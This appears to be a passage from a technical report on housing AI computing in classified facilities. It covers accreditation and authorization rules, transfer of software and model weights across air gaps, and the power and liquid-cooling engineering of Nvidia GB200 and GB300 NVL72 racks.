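Accreditation covers only the building. For the computers, the agencies follow Directive 503, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, which the Director of National Intelligence signed in its current form in October 2024. Under the directive, a security assessor examines the system and an authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The assessor and the official must be different people, and the official must be a government employee, so the cloud company cannot approve its own system.

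The official can authorize the system, with or without conditions, or refuse. ODNI requires a decision for each system, at each classification level and in each environment. A company with an approved Secret cloud therefore needs another approval to run the same software in its Top Secret cloud. The second review may be quicker, because agencies should accept each other's assessments where they can and test whatever differs in the new setting.

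Some of the rules behind Directive 503 changed in 2026. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026), the president rescinded a 2022 memorandum that the directive cites for its "zero trust" policy of continuously checking users and devices, even inside the network. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires agencies to follow the standards of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, on all national security systems. ODNI may have to update the directive, but agencies still need the directive's authorization process.

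The Defense Department has its own process for approving clouds, in which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assesses a provider's service and can grant a provisional authorization to host defense work up to a certain impact level. STIG Viewer's *The Mission Owners must select and configure a cloud service offering (CSO)* (2025) reproduces the rule that Secret data, at Level 6, needs a dedicated cloud in a building approved for classified processing. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains that software can separate one federal customer from another, but non-federal customers must be on physically separate equipment. The provider's staff also face citizenship restrictions. Microsoft and AWS both have clouds approved at this level.

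Officials and companies also use the term Impact Level 7 for more highly classified environments, but DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) stops at Level 6 and leaves anything above Secret to other policies. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) summarizes a later release that changed the rules on facilities and staff, and the summary mentions no level above 6 either. A claim that a system runs at Level 7 is therefore hard to check against a public standard. Level 6 approval would not be enough for a hall that will hold SCI, though some of the evidence from that approval could be reused.

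### Getting hardware, software and models across the air gap

New hardware can cross an air gap fairly easily because it has never held classified data, but someone may have tampered with it. Under Directive 503, ODNI treats the supply chain as part of a system's security, so the company has to consider who made the parts, who handled them and what software they contain. When a rack arrives, staff can check its serial numbers and seals, and confirm that its built-in software matches the manufacturer's version before connecting it.

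Software takes more work than in a commercial data center, where machines can download updates automatically. Neither Directive 503 nor Directive 705 gives a step-by-step procedure for moving it, but a typical transfer goes roughly like this:

1. Staff download the update on an unclassified computer and check the developer's digital signature, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since.
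2. They scan it for malicious code and copy it to a clean disk.
3. An authorized person carries the disk to the classified side, where staff check and scan the files again.
4. They install the update on a few test machines, and on the rest once it has worked and the people responsible for the system have approved the change.

Some agencies use a "data diode", a device that physically limits data to one direction. It avoids the need to carry disks, though a system with one would not meet the strict definition of an air gap. Moving data out is harder, because someone must check that no classified information leaves with it. This can be a problem even for routine software. According to ISOO's minutes, contractors asked for guidance on licenses and firmware updates that need to send something back for validation when no internet connection is available.

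An AI model crosses in the same way. The 1,000 gigabytes of weights in the trillion-parameter example would fit on a single large solid-state drive, and staff could copy them in just over eight minutes at two gigabytes a second. The armed guards and locked briefcases at Los Alamos protected the weights from theft, because the weights were valuable to OpenAI even before they had any contact with classified data.

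Agencies can use a signature to confirm that the weights are the ones the developer released, but they have to test separately whether the model behaves well, along with the software that runs it and its access to files. If the developer releases a new version every few months, a slow review can leave cleared users a version or two behind even when they have plenty of GPUs.

### Parts that fail

A commercial customer can usually return a broken part to the manufacturer, which repairs or replaces it and learns from the fault. In a classified hall, the part may contain classified data, and staff may be unable to erase a broken drive. Even a working solid-state drive is hard to erase completely because it spreads data across its memory cells to even out wear, and old copies can remain in cells that ordinary commands do not reach. Staff may therefore have to shred a drive that the manufacturer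 would have replaced under warranty.

GPUs are less clear-cut. Their main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a server board also has small chips that keep their contents, such as those that store its startup software. Whether the operator can release the board depends on what those chips could have recorded and what the agency will accept.

The closest public rule covers spills, in which classified data ends up on a system not approved for it. According to ISOO's minutes, the government owner of the data decides whether the contractor can clean the drive or must destroy it. Contractors said that work on a common approach to solid-state drives had stalled, although the Energy Department had settled its own procedures. An operator would be wise to keep more spare parts on site than a commercial data center does, and to agree with the manufacturer beforehand on which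 parts will not be returned.

### How long it takes, and why a finished hall needs more than a new label

Public estimates of how long the whole process takes come from people who deal mainly with contractors' offices and workshops. Cushman & Wakefield, a real-estate firm that gains when contractors invest early, estimates 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Stolley and colleagues estimate 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone, as do the contractors in ISOO's minutes. These figures are compatible if much of the accreditation overlaps with construction, which is plausible because the official reviews the plans before work begins.

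Authorizing the computers can take less time. The Defense Department agency that oversees contractors' classified systems said at the same meeting that it took 64 days on average, against a limit of 90. If the company in the example matched these figures and left the authorization until last, it would need about 14 to 26 months. But a large cloud region is more complicated than most contractors' systems, and power equipment can take longer than either approval.

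Starting with a finished commercial hall would save some of this time. The official could accept its concrete walls and the campus fence, and the company would already have power and cooling. But nobody would have searched the builders or watched them close the walls. Ducts might lack bars, and pipes for the hall next door might run overhead. Other customers might share the equipment, and engineers elsewhere might manage it over the internet.

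ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) covers existing buildings and renovations as well as new construction, so an existing data hall can be converted. The accrediting official can also approve an unusual solution if it protects the hall as well as the standard one. When a SCIF abroad expands into an area without Secret-level controls, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires "maximum demolition" of the new space first. It has no such rule for domestic construction, but Stolley and colleagues warn that adding radio shielding to an existing SCIF may cost more than rebuilding it, and that tenants would have to move out during the work. In a data hall, expensive GPUs would sit idle for months.

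The chips themselves are much easier to convert. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network within about three months of receiving OpenAI's model, but the laboratory already had guards, cleared staff and classified networks.

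## 2024: the Grace Blackwell rack and the electricity it needs

Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72 rack in March 2024. Several manufacturers sell it, but they follow Nvidia's design, so a building has to meet much the same requirements whoever supplies it. Later that year Nvidia released the design to the Open Compute Project, an industry group for sharing hardware designs (Nvidia, 2024).

### Inside the cabinet

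The rack is about 2.2 meters tall, 0.6 meters wide and 1.1 meters deep. Most of the electronics sit in shallow drawers called trays, each 1.75 inches high. Nvidia's *Hardware* lists 18 compute trays and nine NVLink switch trays. Each compute tray holds two superchips, with a total of two Grace CPUs and four Blackwell GPUs, along with drives and the network cards that connect it to other racks. Each switch tray holds two chips that pass data between GPUs. The rack also has two small network switches for managing the equipment and six or eight power shelves, which convert the building's electricity for the trays.

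Besides its 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory, the rack has up to 17 terabytes of slower memory attached to the CPUs, according to Supermicro's *SuperServer srs-gb200-nvl72*. Software can use the CPU memory for data that the GPUs need less often.

HPE, another manufacturer, gives a weight of 3,300 pounds (about 1,500 kilograms) for the GB300 NVL72, a later version with the same layout and more powerful GPUs. The 27 trays together weigh about 675 kilograms, based on the weights in Lenovo's product guide, so more than half of the rack's weight is in the frame, cables, power equipment, pipes and coolant. Nvidia added over 100 pounds of steel to the frame, partly because it has to withstand 6,000 pounds of force from the connectors between the trays and the rack.

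### Why the GPUs have to sit together

At the back of the rack, 5,184 copper cables connect every GPU to every switch chip, according to LightCounting (2024), a firm that studies network equipment. Each of the 72 GPUs has 18 ports, and each port needs four cables, two for each direction (72 × 18 × 4 = 5,184).

Plain copper cables need no power of their own, but at NVLink's speed the signal weakens so quickly that they work over only a meter or two. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the total length of the rack's cables at two miles in a keynote quoted by SemiAnalysis, which makes the average cable about 62 centimeters long. In *Case Study*, Nvidia engineer Norton (2025) showed the nine switch trays in the middle of the rack, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other. This keeps the longest cables short. He also said a reduction of about 120 millimeters across the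 stack improved the signal.

Optical fiber would let designers spread the GPUs around the hall, but each link would need transceivers to convert between electrical signals and light. Huang said that the transceivers and related chips would have used 20 kilowatts, about a sixth of what the rack draws. Nvidia avoided this power use by packing the GPUs close together, which concentrated their power and heat. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* calls this a "performance-density trap".

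An operator can partly escape the trap by using more power overall. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta spread each 72-GPU machine over two cabinets, mainly to give each GPU a faster connection to the rest of the data center. Each cabinet has nine switch trays, so the pair has 36 switch chips instead of 18. Meta budgets about 520 watts for each chip, so the extra 18 use about 9 kilowatts, before counting the links between the cabinets.

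### From the utility line to the chip

Power is voltage multiplied by current, so the same power can travel as a small current at high voltage or a large current at low voltage. A conductor wastes power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Engineers therefore keep the voltage high for most of the distance and lower it in steps as the electricity approaches the chips. For a rack drawing 132 kilowatts, ignoring losses, the steps look roughly like this:

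| Stage | Voltage | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Utility supply | 35,000 volts AC | 2 amperes |
| Distribution inside the building | 415 volts AC | 184 amperes |
| Busbar in the rack | 50 volts DC | 2,640 amperes |
| Each GPU | about 1 volt DC | 1,200 amperes |

The first two stages use alternating current (AC), and the table gives the current in each of the three main conductors. The rack converts the AC to direct current (DC), which flows in one direction.

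A transformer at the site lowers the utility's voltage to 415 volts, or 480 in many US data centers. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the computers running until backup generators start. Enclosed conductors called busways carry it along the rows of racks, and a heavy cable connects each power shelf to a busway.

A hall needs spare equipment at most of these stages. Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* (2024), a hall design, arranges 48 NVL72 racks in six groups of eight. Two groups and their supporting equipment draw about 2.3 megawatts. The design includes four UPS units for them, each able to supply roughly 1.2 megawatts, so the racks can keep running if one unit fails. Operators also prefer two separate supplies, though the SCIF rules make this harder.

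Each power shelf converts AC to about 50 volts DC and can deliver 33 kilowatts. At full load on a 415-volt supply, it draws about 47 amperes. HPE and Lenovo specify 60-ampere connections, which fits the usual US practice of keeping continuous loads at or below 80 percent of a circuit's rating.

The shelves feed a busbar, a thick copper bar at the back of the rack that the trays clip onto. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL Racks*, the earlier bar could carry about 35 kilowatts and Nvidia needed about four times as much. The new bar can carry 1,400 amperes, twice the earlier standard, which at 50 volts is only 70 kilowatts. The position of the shelves probably makes up the difference. Some sit at the top of the rack and some at the bottom, so current enters from both ends and no point on the bar carries all of it.

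More converters in the trays lower the voltage again, to about one volt at the GPU. Nvidia estimates that a conventional chain of converters can lose more than 10 percent of the power between the utility and the chips. Nvidia expects the copper and power shelves to take up too much room above about 200 kilowatts per rack, so it plans to supply later racks at 800 volts DC.

### How much power to plan for

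Manufacturers publish several figures for the same rack. Nvidia gives about 120 kilowatts for its own version of the GB200 NVL72, while HPE gives 132. Adding up the parts gives an idea of where the power goes:

| Part | Number | Maximum for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell GPU and its memory | 72 | 1,200 watts | 86.4 kilowatts |
| Grace CPU and its memory | 36 | 300 watts | 10.8 kilowatts |
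| NVLink switch chip | 18 | 580 watts | 10.4 kilowatts |
| Network cards, drives, fans and conversion losses | | | 12 to 24 kilowatts |
| Whole rack | | | 120 to 132 kilowatts |

The GPU and switch figures come from Ardestani and colleagues, and the CPU figure comes from Lenovo's guide to the GB300, which uses the same CPU. The fourth row is the remainder. The parts rarely all reach their maximum power at the same time. Meta, for example, expects a CPU and its memory to use only 100 watts, and subtracts another 10 percent from the total for its own racks. A rack could therefore run a heavy workload at 120 kilowatts, but it would be safer to design a hall for 132 kilowatts per rack.

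The eight power shelves could deliver 264 kilowatts, much more than this, but half are there in case the other half fail. If four shelves connect to each of two supplies, the rack still has 132 kilowatts after losing one supply. Supermicro therefore lists 132 kilowatts as the total power of its eight shelves. HPE gives the same figure for the rack's consumption, but as an estimate of demand rather than a limit on supply.

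That leaves little or no margin, since Supermicro lists operating power of up to 135 kilowatts. According to Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, the shelves have a "power brake" connection, which presumably slows the GPUs when supply falls short.

Some racks, including the one on Gigabyte's product page *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, have only six power shelves. Together these can deliver 198 kilowatts. If one shelf fails, the remaining 165 kilowatts are still enough to run the rack at full power. But if the shelves are split evenly between two power feeds and one feed fails, only 99 kilowatts remain, which is not enough. Lenovo describes its own six-shelf GB300 rack as non-redundant.

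The GB300 needs somewhat more power than the GB200, and its manufacturers also publish a figure for short peaks:

| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power of each GPU | 1,200 watts | 1,400 watts |
| Memory of each GPU | 186 gigabytes | 279 gigabytes |
| Sustained power of the rack | 120 to 135 kilowatts | 132 to 142 kilowatts |
| Short peaks | — | about 155 kilowatts |
| Capacity HPE suggests for the busways | — | 192 kilowatts |
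| Supply from eight shelves | 264 kilowatts | 264 kilowatts |
| Supply from four shelves | 132 kilowatts | 132 kilowatts |

The 142-kilowatt figure comes from a reference design, reported by DataCentreNews UK, that allows 132 kilowatts for the GB200. An agency that designs a hall for exactly 132 kilowatts per rack could therefore lack the capacity for the next version, even though the cabinet looks almost the same. HPE's suggestion of 192 kilowatts leaves room for peaks and perhaps for later equipment.

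Both versions use far more power than the racks in most existing halls. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific puts a traditional rack at 5 to 15 kilowatts. Meta allots 17.7 kilowatts to a rack of 16 H100 GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, or 1.1 per GPU. An NVL72 rack at 120 kilowatts uses 1.7 per GPU. Most of the increase comes from fitting 4.5 times as many GPUs in the rack, since the power per GPU rose by only about half.

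Nvidia gives a smaller increase in power per rack, 3.4 times, from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell. That implies an earlier rack that drew about 35 kilowatts and held roughly twice as many H100s as Meta puts in a cabinet. A hall built for such racks would be easier to adapt, but each rack position would still need more than three times as much power.

### Sudden changes in power

The building must also handle rapid changes in power use. During model training, thousands of GPUs alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, and most of them can go nearly idle at once during an exchange. An H100's power use then drops 80 percent within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth such drops. Nvidia describes racks swinging between about 30 and 100 percent of full power.

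For a rack that uses 120 kilowatts, that is a swing of 84 kilowatts. The combined power use of fifty racks working on the same training job would swing by 4.2 megawatts. In an ordinary data center, the changes from thousands of unrelated tasks mostly cancel out.

Power stations can't follow changes this fast. The speed of a generator's heavy rotor sets the frequency of the supply. The rotor speeds up if demand suddenly falls, because the turbine keeps pushing it, and slows down if demand jumps. Operators or automatic controls then adjust the turbine, but Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* estimates that power stations take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase. In the meantime, the grid can absorb a small difference between supply and demand, but a large one pushes its voltage and frequency outside the safe range.

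Repeated power swings can also damage machinery. The long shaft between a turbine and its generator twists slightly under load and, like a spring, has natural rates at which it twists back and forth. If power swings at one of those rates, each swing increases the twisting. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that sudden steps in demand can set off this twisting and endanger generators. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), synchronized AI work also wears out turbine shafts faster.

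Some grid operators limit how fast a large customer's demand may change. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports limits of 10 megawatts a minute in Alberta and 60 in Denmark. Under Alberta's limit, the fifty racks would have to spread each change of 4.2 megawatts over about 25 seconds.

The effect is larger on a backup generator, which has few other loads to steady it. In a presentation hosted by Sandia National Laboratories, Vertiv (2025) showed measurements from H100 GPUs. On a generator, the voltage varied by about 10 percent and the frequency by about 3 hertz (5 percent of the 60-hertz US standard). On a UPS, the voltage changed by less than 2 volts, and the battery supplied no power. A secure site that expects to run on its own generators during a long outage would need to test them with this kind of load.

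Nvidia deals with the swings in three ways in the GB300:

1. When a job starts, the rack's controls limit each GPU's power and raise the limit gradually.
2. While the job runs, capacitors in the power shelves store energy when the GPUs need little and release it when they need more.
3. When the GPUs go idle, a "burner" mode makes them keep using power. If the job does not resume, the burner reduces the power slowly.

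The capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU, or 4,680 for the rack. That would cover an 84-kilowatt swing for about 56 milliseconds. They can smooth the quick dips during training, but longer changes require the power limit and the burner.

Nvidia tested the new shelves in a GB200 rack while training a language model. Peak demand on the grid fell by 30 percent, and the rapid changes in demand mostly disappeared. The test is good evidence that the capacitors work, but it covered only one type of job, and jobs with a smoother load would benefit less. Nvidia said it would offer the shelves for the GB200.

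If peaks are lower, a hall can hold more racks on the same supply, but the burner uses electricity without doing useful work. Meta uses a similar method in software, giving idle GPUs meaningless calculations. Ardestani and colleagues found that this removed the pulses in a large training job and slowed the job by less than 3 percent. Meta's method can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU while it runs, so steadying the load uses more energy and produces more heat.

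The classified systems at Los Alamos and Microsoft run models that OpenAI had already trained. Users send questions at different times, so the systems' power draw should swing less than it would during training. An agency that trained a large model on its own classified data would face the larger swings.

### How many racks fit in a ten-megawatt hall

Suppose a hall can draw 10 megawatts in total, including its cooling, and already has the spare UPS units and transformers it needs. Ten megawatts would run 76 NVL72 racks if nothing else drew power, but the real number is lower:

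| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Total supply | 10,000 kilowatts |
| Left for computers, using Epoch AI's factor of 1.2 for cooling and other building loads | 8,330 kilowatts |
| Left after a reserve of 10 percent | 7,500 kilowatts |
| Needed for each NVL72 rack, with its share of storage and networking | 144 kilowatts |
| NVL72 racks the hall can run | 52 |

The figure of 144 kilowatts per rack comes from Vertiv's design, which pairs each 130-kilowatt rack with a 14-kilowatt rack of supporting equipment. The 52 racks would hold 3,744 GPUs. A design in Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* (2025) has 48 NVL72 racks in a 7.4-megawatt room, or 154 kilowatts per rack. At that rate, the hall in the example could run 48 racks.

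Meta's experience suggests that a 10 percent reserve is reasonable. Between 5 and 10 percent of its site's power went unused because the racks did not divide evenly among the main switchboards. Moving the GPU racks to use this power would have required laying new optical fiber and interrupting work. The reserve also allows for brief overloads. One of Meta's power panels can run 10 percent over its limit for 17 minutes, but at 40 percent over it shuts off within a minute.

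Cooling makes a larger difference. At Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for smaller operators, the hall could run only 44 racks. Meta planned to use 10 percent of its supply for cooling. That share would let the hall run 56 racks, but Meta found that cooling could briefly exceed it in summer.

Floor space is unlikely to limit the number of racks. If the builder had planned the hall for ordinary 10-kilowatt racks, 7,500 kilowatts would have supported 750 of them, which would need about 18,750 square feet at 25 square feet each. The 52 NVL72 racks and 52 supporting racks would fill 104 of those 750 positions. Even with space for wiring and cooling equipment, most of the floor would be empty. Putting an NVL72 rack in every position would require about 98 megawatts for those racks alone, nearly ten times the hall's supply.

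An operator can also fit in more racks by limiting each GPU's power. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would make each GPU 5 percent slower in training. In the example, this would save 14.4 kilowatts per rack and make room for 57 racks, which would do about as much work as 54 at full power. Meta projected a larger gain of 9 percent for its own site. It first chose a limit of 960 watts, then raised it to 1,020 after measuring how much power the racks used.

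The loss may be even smaller for an agency that mainly runs finished models. Ardestani and colleagues found that the GPU's memory bandwidth stayed the same down to 1,000 watts, then fell by 15 percent at 800 watts. Since memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model can reply, users might hardly notice the lower setting.

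## How liquid cooling removes the heat of a Grace Blackwell rack

An NVL72 rack needs liquid cooling because fans alone cannot practically remove 120 kilowatts of heat from a single cabinet. The building then has to transfer the heat to the outdoor air.

### Why air is not enough

A fluid flowing past something hot removes heat at a rate given by a simple formula:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

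Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram of the fluid by 1°C. If the fluid may warm by 12°C on its way through the rack, removing 120 kilowatts takes these flows:

| | Air | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Specific heat | 1.005 kilojoules | 4.18 kilojoules |
| Mass flow | 9.95 kilograms a second | 2.4 kilograms a second |
| Density | 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter | about 1,000 kilograms per cubic meter |
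| Volume flow | 8.3 cubic meters a second | 0.0024 cubic meters a second |

Cooling the rack would take about 500,000 liters of air or 144 liters of water a minute. The volume of water is about 3,500 times smaller, mostly because water is much denser than air.

Nvidia correctly says that the air would have to be colder than freezing or move at near-gale speeds to cool the rack. The fronts of the 27 trays together measure about half a square meter, so 8.3 cubic meters of air a second would have to enter at about 16 meters a second (36 miles an hour), which is a near gale on the Beaufort scale. If electronics blocked half of the opening, the speed would double to nearly hurricane strength.

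Colder air would allow less airflow. A 20-kilowatt rack needs about 1.4 cubic meters of air a second. At that flow rate, 120 kilowatts would warm the air by 72°C, so air leaving at 45°C would have to enter at −27°C.

Stronger fans are a poor solution because their power use rises with roughly the cube of the airflow. Six times the air through the same rack takes about 216 times the power. If the fans in the 20-kilowatt rack used half a kilowatt, the stronger ones would use about 108 kilowatts, almost as much as the computers.

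Larger metal fins on the chips would help, but they would need taller trays, and the short NVLink cables leave little room for those.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

In direct-to-chip cooling, the heat passes through six stages:

1. **Cold plate.** A metal plate with fine internal channels presses against the chip, and coolant flows through the channels. A 1,200-watt GPU needs about 1.8 liters a minute if the coolant warms by 10°C, roughly the flow of a slow kitchen tap.
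2. **Hoses and couplings.** Short hoses carry the warm coolant to the back of the tray. The couplings there have valves that close when someone pulls the tray out, so only a few drops escape. Norton describes them as "blind mate", meaning that they connect by themselves when a technician slides the tray in.
3. **Manifold.** Two vertical pipes at the back of the rack serve all 27 trays. One delivers cool liquid and the other collects warm liquid. Nvidia standardized the part, and ServeTheHome's *This is the NVIDIA MGX 44RU Manifold for Liquid Cooling* found versions from eight suppliers at Nvidia's 2025 conference.
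4. **Coolant distribution unit (CDU).** Pumps circulate the coolant through a heat exchanger, where thin metal walls separate it from the building's water. Heat crosses the walls, but the liquids never mix.
5. **Building water loop.** Larger pipes carry the heat out of the hall.
6. **Outdoor equipment.** A dry cooler blows outdoor air over finned coils, as a car radiator does. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water instead. In hot weather a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, may have to cool the water further.

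Because the two loops are separate, the operator can use a clean, treated liquid next to the chips and ordinary treated water in the rest of the building. Gigabyte still sets a quality standard for the building's water, because dirt could clog the CDU's heat exchanger.

Some CDUs fit inside the rack and serve only that rack. Gigabyte offers one that can remove 200 kilowatts of heat, and Supermicro (2025) offers one that can remove 250. Larger units stand in the row and serve several racks. HPE allows at most eight GB300 racks on a 1.3-megawatt unit, although their coolant carries only about 0.95 megawatts of heat in total. The limit leaves a margin for peaks, and it may also reflect how much liquid the pumps can move.

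The coolant in the 52-rack hall described earlier would collect about 6 megawatts of heat. If the building's water warmed by 10°C and flowed at two meters a second, one supply pipe and one return pipe, each about 30 centimeters across, could carry that heat away. Air ducts would need about 83 square meters of openings in each direction to do the same, at the temperature rise and air speed assumed earlier for a SCIF.

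### Flow, temperature and pressure

Published flow rates for these racks vary because the required flow depends on the coolant's temperature. Lenovo specifies five combinations of flow rate and coolant temperature for the GB300 version. The last column is calculated from the formula, using the 118 kilowatts that Lenovo says the coolant removes and a specific heat of about 4 kilojoules per liter per degree Celsius.

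| Coolant entering the rack | Flow | Pressure lost in the rack | Coolant leaving the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 59 liters a minute | 2.3 psi | 55°C |
| 30°C | 71 liters a minute | 3.2 psi | 55°C |
| 35°C | 89 liters a minute | 4.9 psi | 55°C |
| 40°C | 119 liters a minute | 8.5 psi | 55°C |
| 45°C | 177 liters a minute | 18.4 psi | 55°C |

The coolant leaves at 55°C in every case, so Lenovo evidently chose the flow rates to keep that temperature fixed. Coolant that enters at 25°C can warm by 30°C, while coolant that enters at 45°C can warm by only 10°C and has to flow three times as fast to remove the same heat.

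QCT, another manufacturer, gives a flow of up to 130 liters a minute for the GB200, with a maximum inlet temperature of 45°C and a maximum return temperature of 65°C. At 130 liters a minute, the rack's 115 kilowatts would warm the coolant by about 13°C, from 45°C to 58°C, which is above Lenovo's 55°C but within QCT's limit. If the coolant warmed to 65°C, 86 liters a minute would be enough. Flow rates of 80 and 130 liters a minute can therefore both be correct, but a designer needs the corresponding temperatures to use either.

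55°C is the safer of the two return temperatures to plan for. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article about the later Rubin generation, describes coolant entering at 45°C and leaving at about 55°C. Nvidia also sets a maximum return temperature of 55°C for one of its liquid-cooled network switches, which uses the same size of coupling as the rack's trays.

According to the switch's manual, its normal coolant pressure is 2.4 bar, about the pressure in a car tire. The switch can tolerate 5 bar in a fault and bursts at 15. The coolant must not enter below 17°C, probably because moisture from the room would condense on cold pipes.

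Manufacturers differ on which liquid to use. Nvidia specifies PG25, a mixture of 75 percent water and 25 percent propylene glycol, for the switch and for Rubin. The glycol slows bacterial growth and lowers the freezing point. Lenovo supports PG25 but recommends deionized water, which is filtered to remove dissolved salts. Water carries slightly more heat than PG25, flows more easily and is simpler to dispose of, but it depends more on added chemicals to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth.

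### The heat that still goes into the air

Liquid cools only part of a Grace Blackwell rack. In the GB200, cold plates cool the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switch chips, while fans cool the network cards, drives and power shelves. According to HPE, 115 of the rack's 132 kilowatts go into the liquid and 17 into the air, and QCT gives the same split. The power shelves probably account for about 4 of the 17 kilowatts, since they lose roughly 3 percent of the power they convert.

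In its product guide, Lenovo says liquid removes 90 percent of the GB300's heat and air removes 10 percent, but elsewhere it gives figures of 118 and 18 kilowatts, which put air's share at 13 percent. A designer should size the room's air conditioning for the 18 kilowatts, because 10 percent of the rack's power is only about 13.5 kilowatts, and a system sized for that would be too small.

Each NVL72 rack releases 17 kilowatts of heat into the air, more than a traditional rack gives off in total. In the 52-rack hall, the NVL72 racks would release 884 kilowatts into the air and the supporting racks up to 728 more. Removing this 1.6 megawatts with air that warms by 12°C would take about 111 cubic meters of air per second. Each GB300 rack still has 144 fans in its compute trays, and Lenovo estimates the noise behind the rack at 92 decibels, loud enough that staff need hearing protection.

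The operator can cool this air with units along the walls or between the racks. HPE also sells a rear-door heat exchanger, a water-cooled coil that replaces the back door of the rack and cools the exhaust before it enters the room.

Cooling the air requires colder water than cooling the chips. The rack's air intake must stay at or below 35°C, and a coil cannot cool air below the temperature of the water inside it. One design in Lenovo's general standards for water cooling uses separate loops to supply 45°C water to the cold plates and 17°C water to the rear doors. A Grace Blackwell hall may therefore need a chiller for the eighth of its heat that the air carries, even when it can remove the rest without one.

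### Cooling without chillers

Heat flows only from warmer to cooler things, so a dry cooler can't bring water below the temperature of the outdoor air. In practice the water stays several degrees warmer, and the CDU adds another few degrees between the building's water and the coolant. Gigabyte rates its CDUs with a difference of 4°C. If the dry cooler adds 6°C, a reasonable figure for a large one, the temperatures on a hot day look like this:

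| | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Outdoor air | 35°C |
| Building water leaving the dry cooler | 41°C |
| Coolant entering the rack | 45°C |
| Coolant leaving the rack | 55°C |

With coolant at 45°C, the hall's liquid cooling needs no chiller until the outdoor air passes 35°C. That limit would drop to 15°C if the coolant had to be 25°C, and most US sites would then need chillers for much of the year. Nvidia contrasts the Scottish Highlands with Phoenix, where summer afternoons regularly pass 40°C.

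A chiller typically uses about one kilowatt of electricity to move five kilowatts of heat, so it would use about 24 kilowatts to cool the liquid side of one GB300 rack. Warmer coolant requires more pumping. By Lenovo's figures, pushing the coolant through the rack takes about 16 watts at 25°C and 370 watts at 45°C. Even allowing for inefficient pumps and the rest of the pipework, warm coolant saves far more electricity in chilling than the extra pumping uses.

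The engineering society ASHRAE sorts liquid-cooled buildings into six classes by water temperature, as *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) explains. The number in a class name such as W45 is the maximum in degrees Celsius. The 45°C limit for the rack applies to the coolant, which is warmer than the building's water. A W45 building running at its maximum would deliver coolant at about 49°C, which is too warm for these racks. An agency taking over a hall should check whether its documents give the temperature of the building's water or of the coolant.

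### How much water the racks use

With either liquid or air cooling, a data center's water use depends mainly on whether its outdoor equipment evaporates water. The coolant in a liquid-cooled rack circulates in a closed loop, and the operator rarely has to add more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia aims to solve AI's water consumption problems with direct-to-chip cooling* attributes liquid cooling's water savings to this loop, but an air-cooled data center doesn't use up water at its chips either.

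Nvidia claims that the GB200 NVL72 is 300 times as water-efficient as "traditional air-cooled architectures", but does not specify the outdoor cooling equipment in that baseline. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives a more useful baseline, a conventional system with cooling towers, which uses about 2.6 million gallons of water a year per megawatt.

This figure is plausible. Evaporating a gallon of water absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours, as in the estimate for the NSA's Utah center, so removing a megawatt of heat for a year by evaporation alone would take 3.5 million gallons. In cool weather, some of the heat warms the air directly instead of evaporating water.

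One three-hundredth of 2.6 million gallons is about 8,700 gallons, enough for 22 hours of full evaporation. A site with dry coolers that sprayed water on its coils only on the hottest afternoons could achieve that. The same racks could also save almost nothing:

| Computers | Outdoor equipment | Water per megawatt each year |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled | Chillers with cooling towers | About 2.6 million gallons |
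| Air-cooled | Chillers that release heat through dry coils | Almost none, but more electricity |
| NVL72 racks | Cooling towers | Somewhat less than 2.6 million gallons if there are no chillers |
| NVL72 racks | Dry coolers | Almost none |
| NVL72 racks | Dry coolers with a water spray | Depends on the climate and the coolant temperature |

Nvidia's comparison is therefore fair only for an operator who installs dry coolers but would otherwise have used cooling towers. Liquid cooling helps because the coolant can run warm enough for dry coolers to work in more places.

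The 300-fold figure might also measure water per unit of AI work. Nvidia lists it beside a claim that the rack is 25 times as energy-efficient as the older systems. If both figures describe the same amount of work, the rack would produce 1/25 as much heat, and the change in cooling would account for only the remaining factor of 12.

Some existing designs consume water. The Schneider Electric design for GB200 racks uses coolers with "adiabatic assist", which wet the incoming air to cool it. This works best in dry places. On a 40°C afternoon with 20 percent humidity, evaporation can cool the air to about 23°C. TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is hot water* notes that Nvidia's near-zero water figure comes from a reference design and does not describe what the industry has built. That design is for Rubin racks, which have no fans. A Grace Blackwell hall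 must also cool its air, which may use some water.

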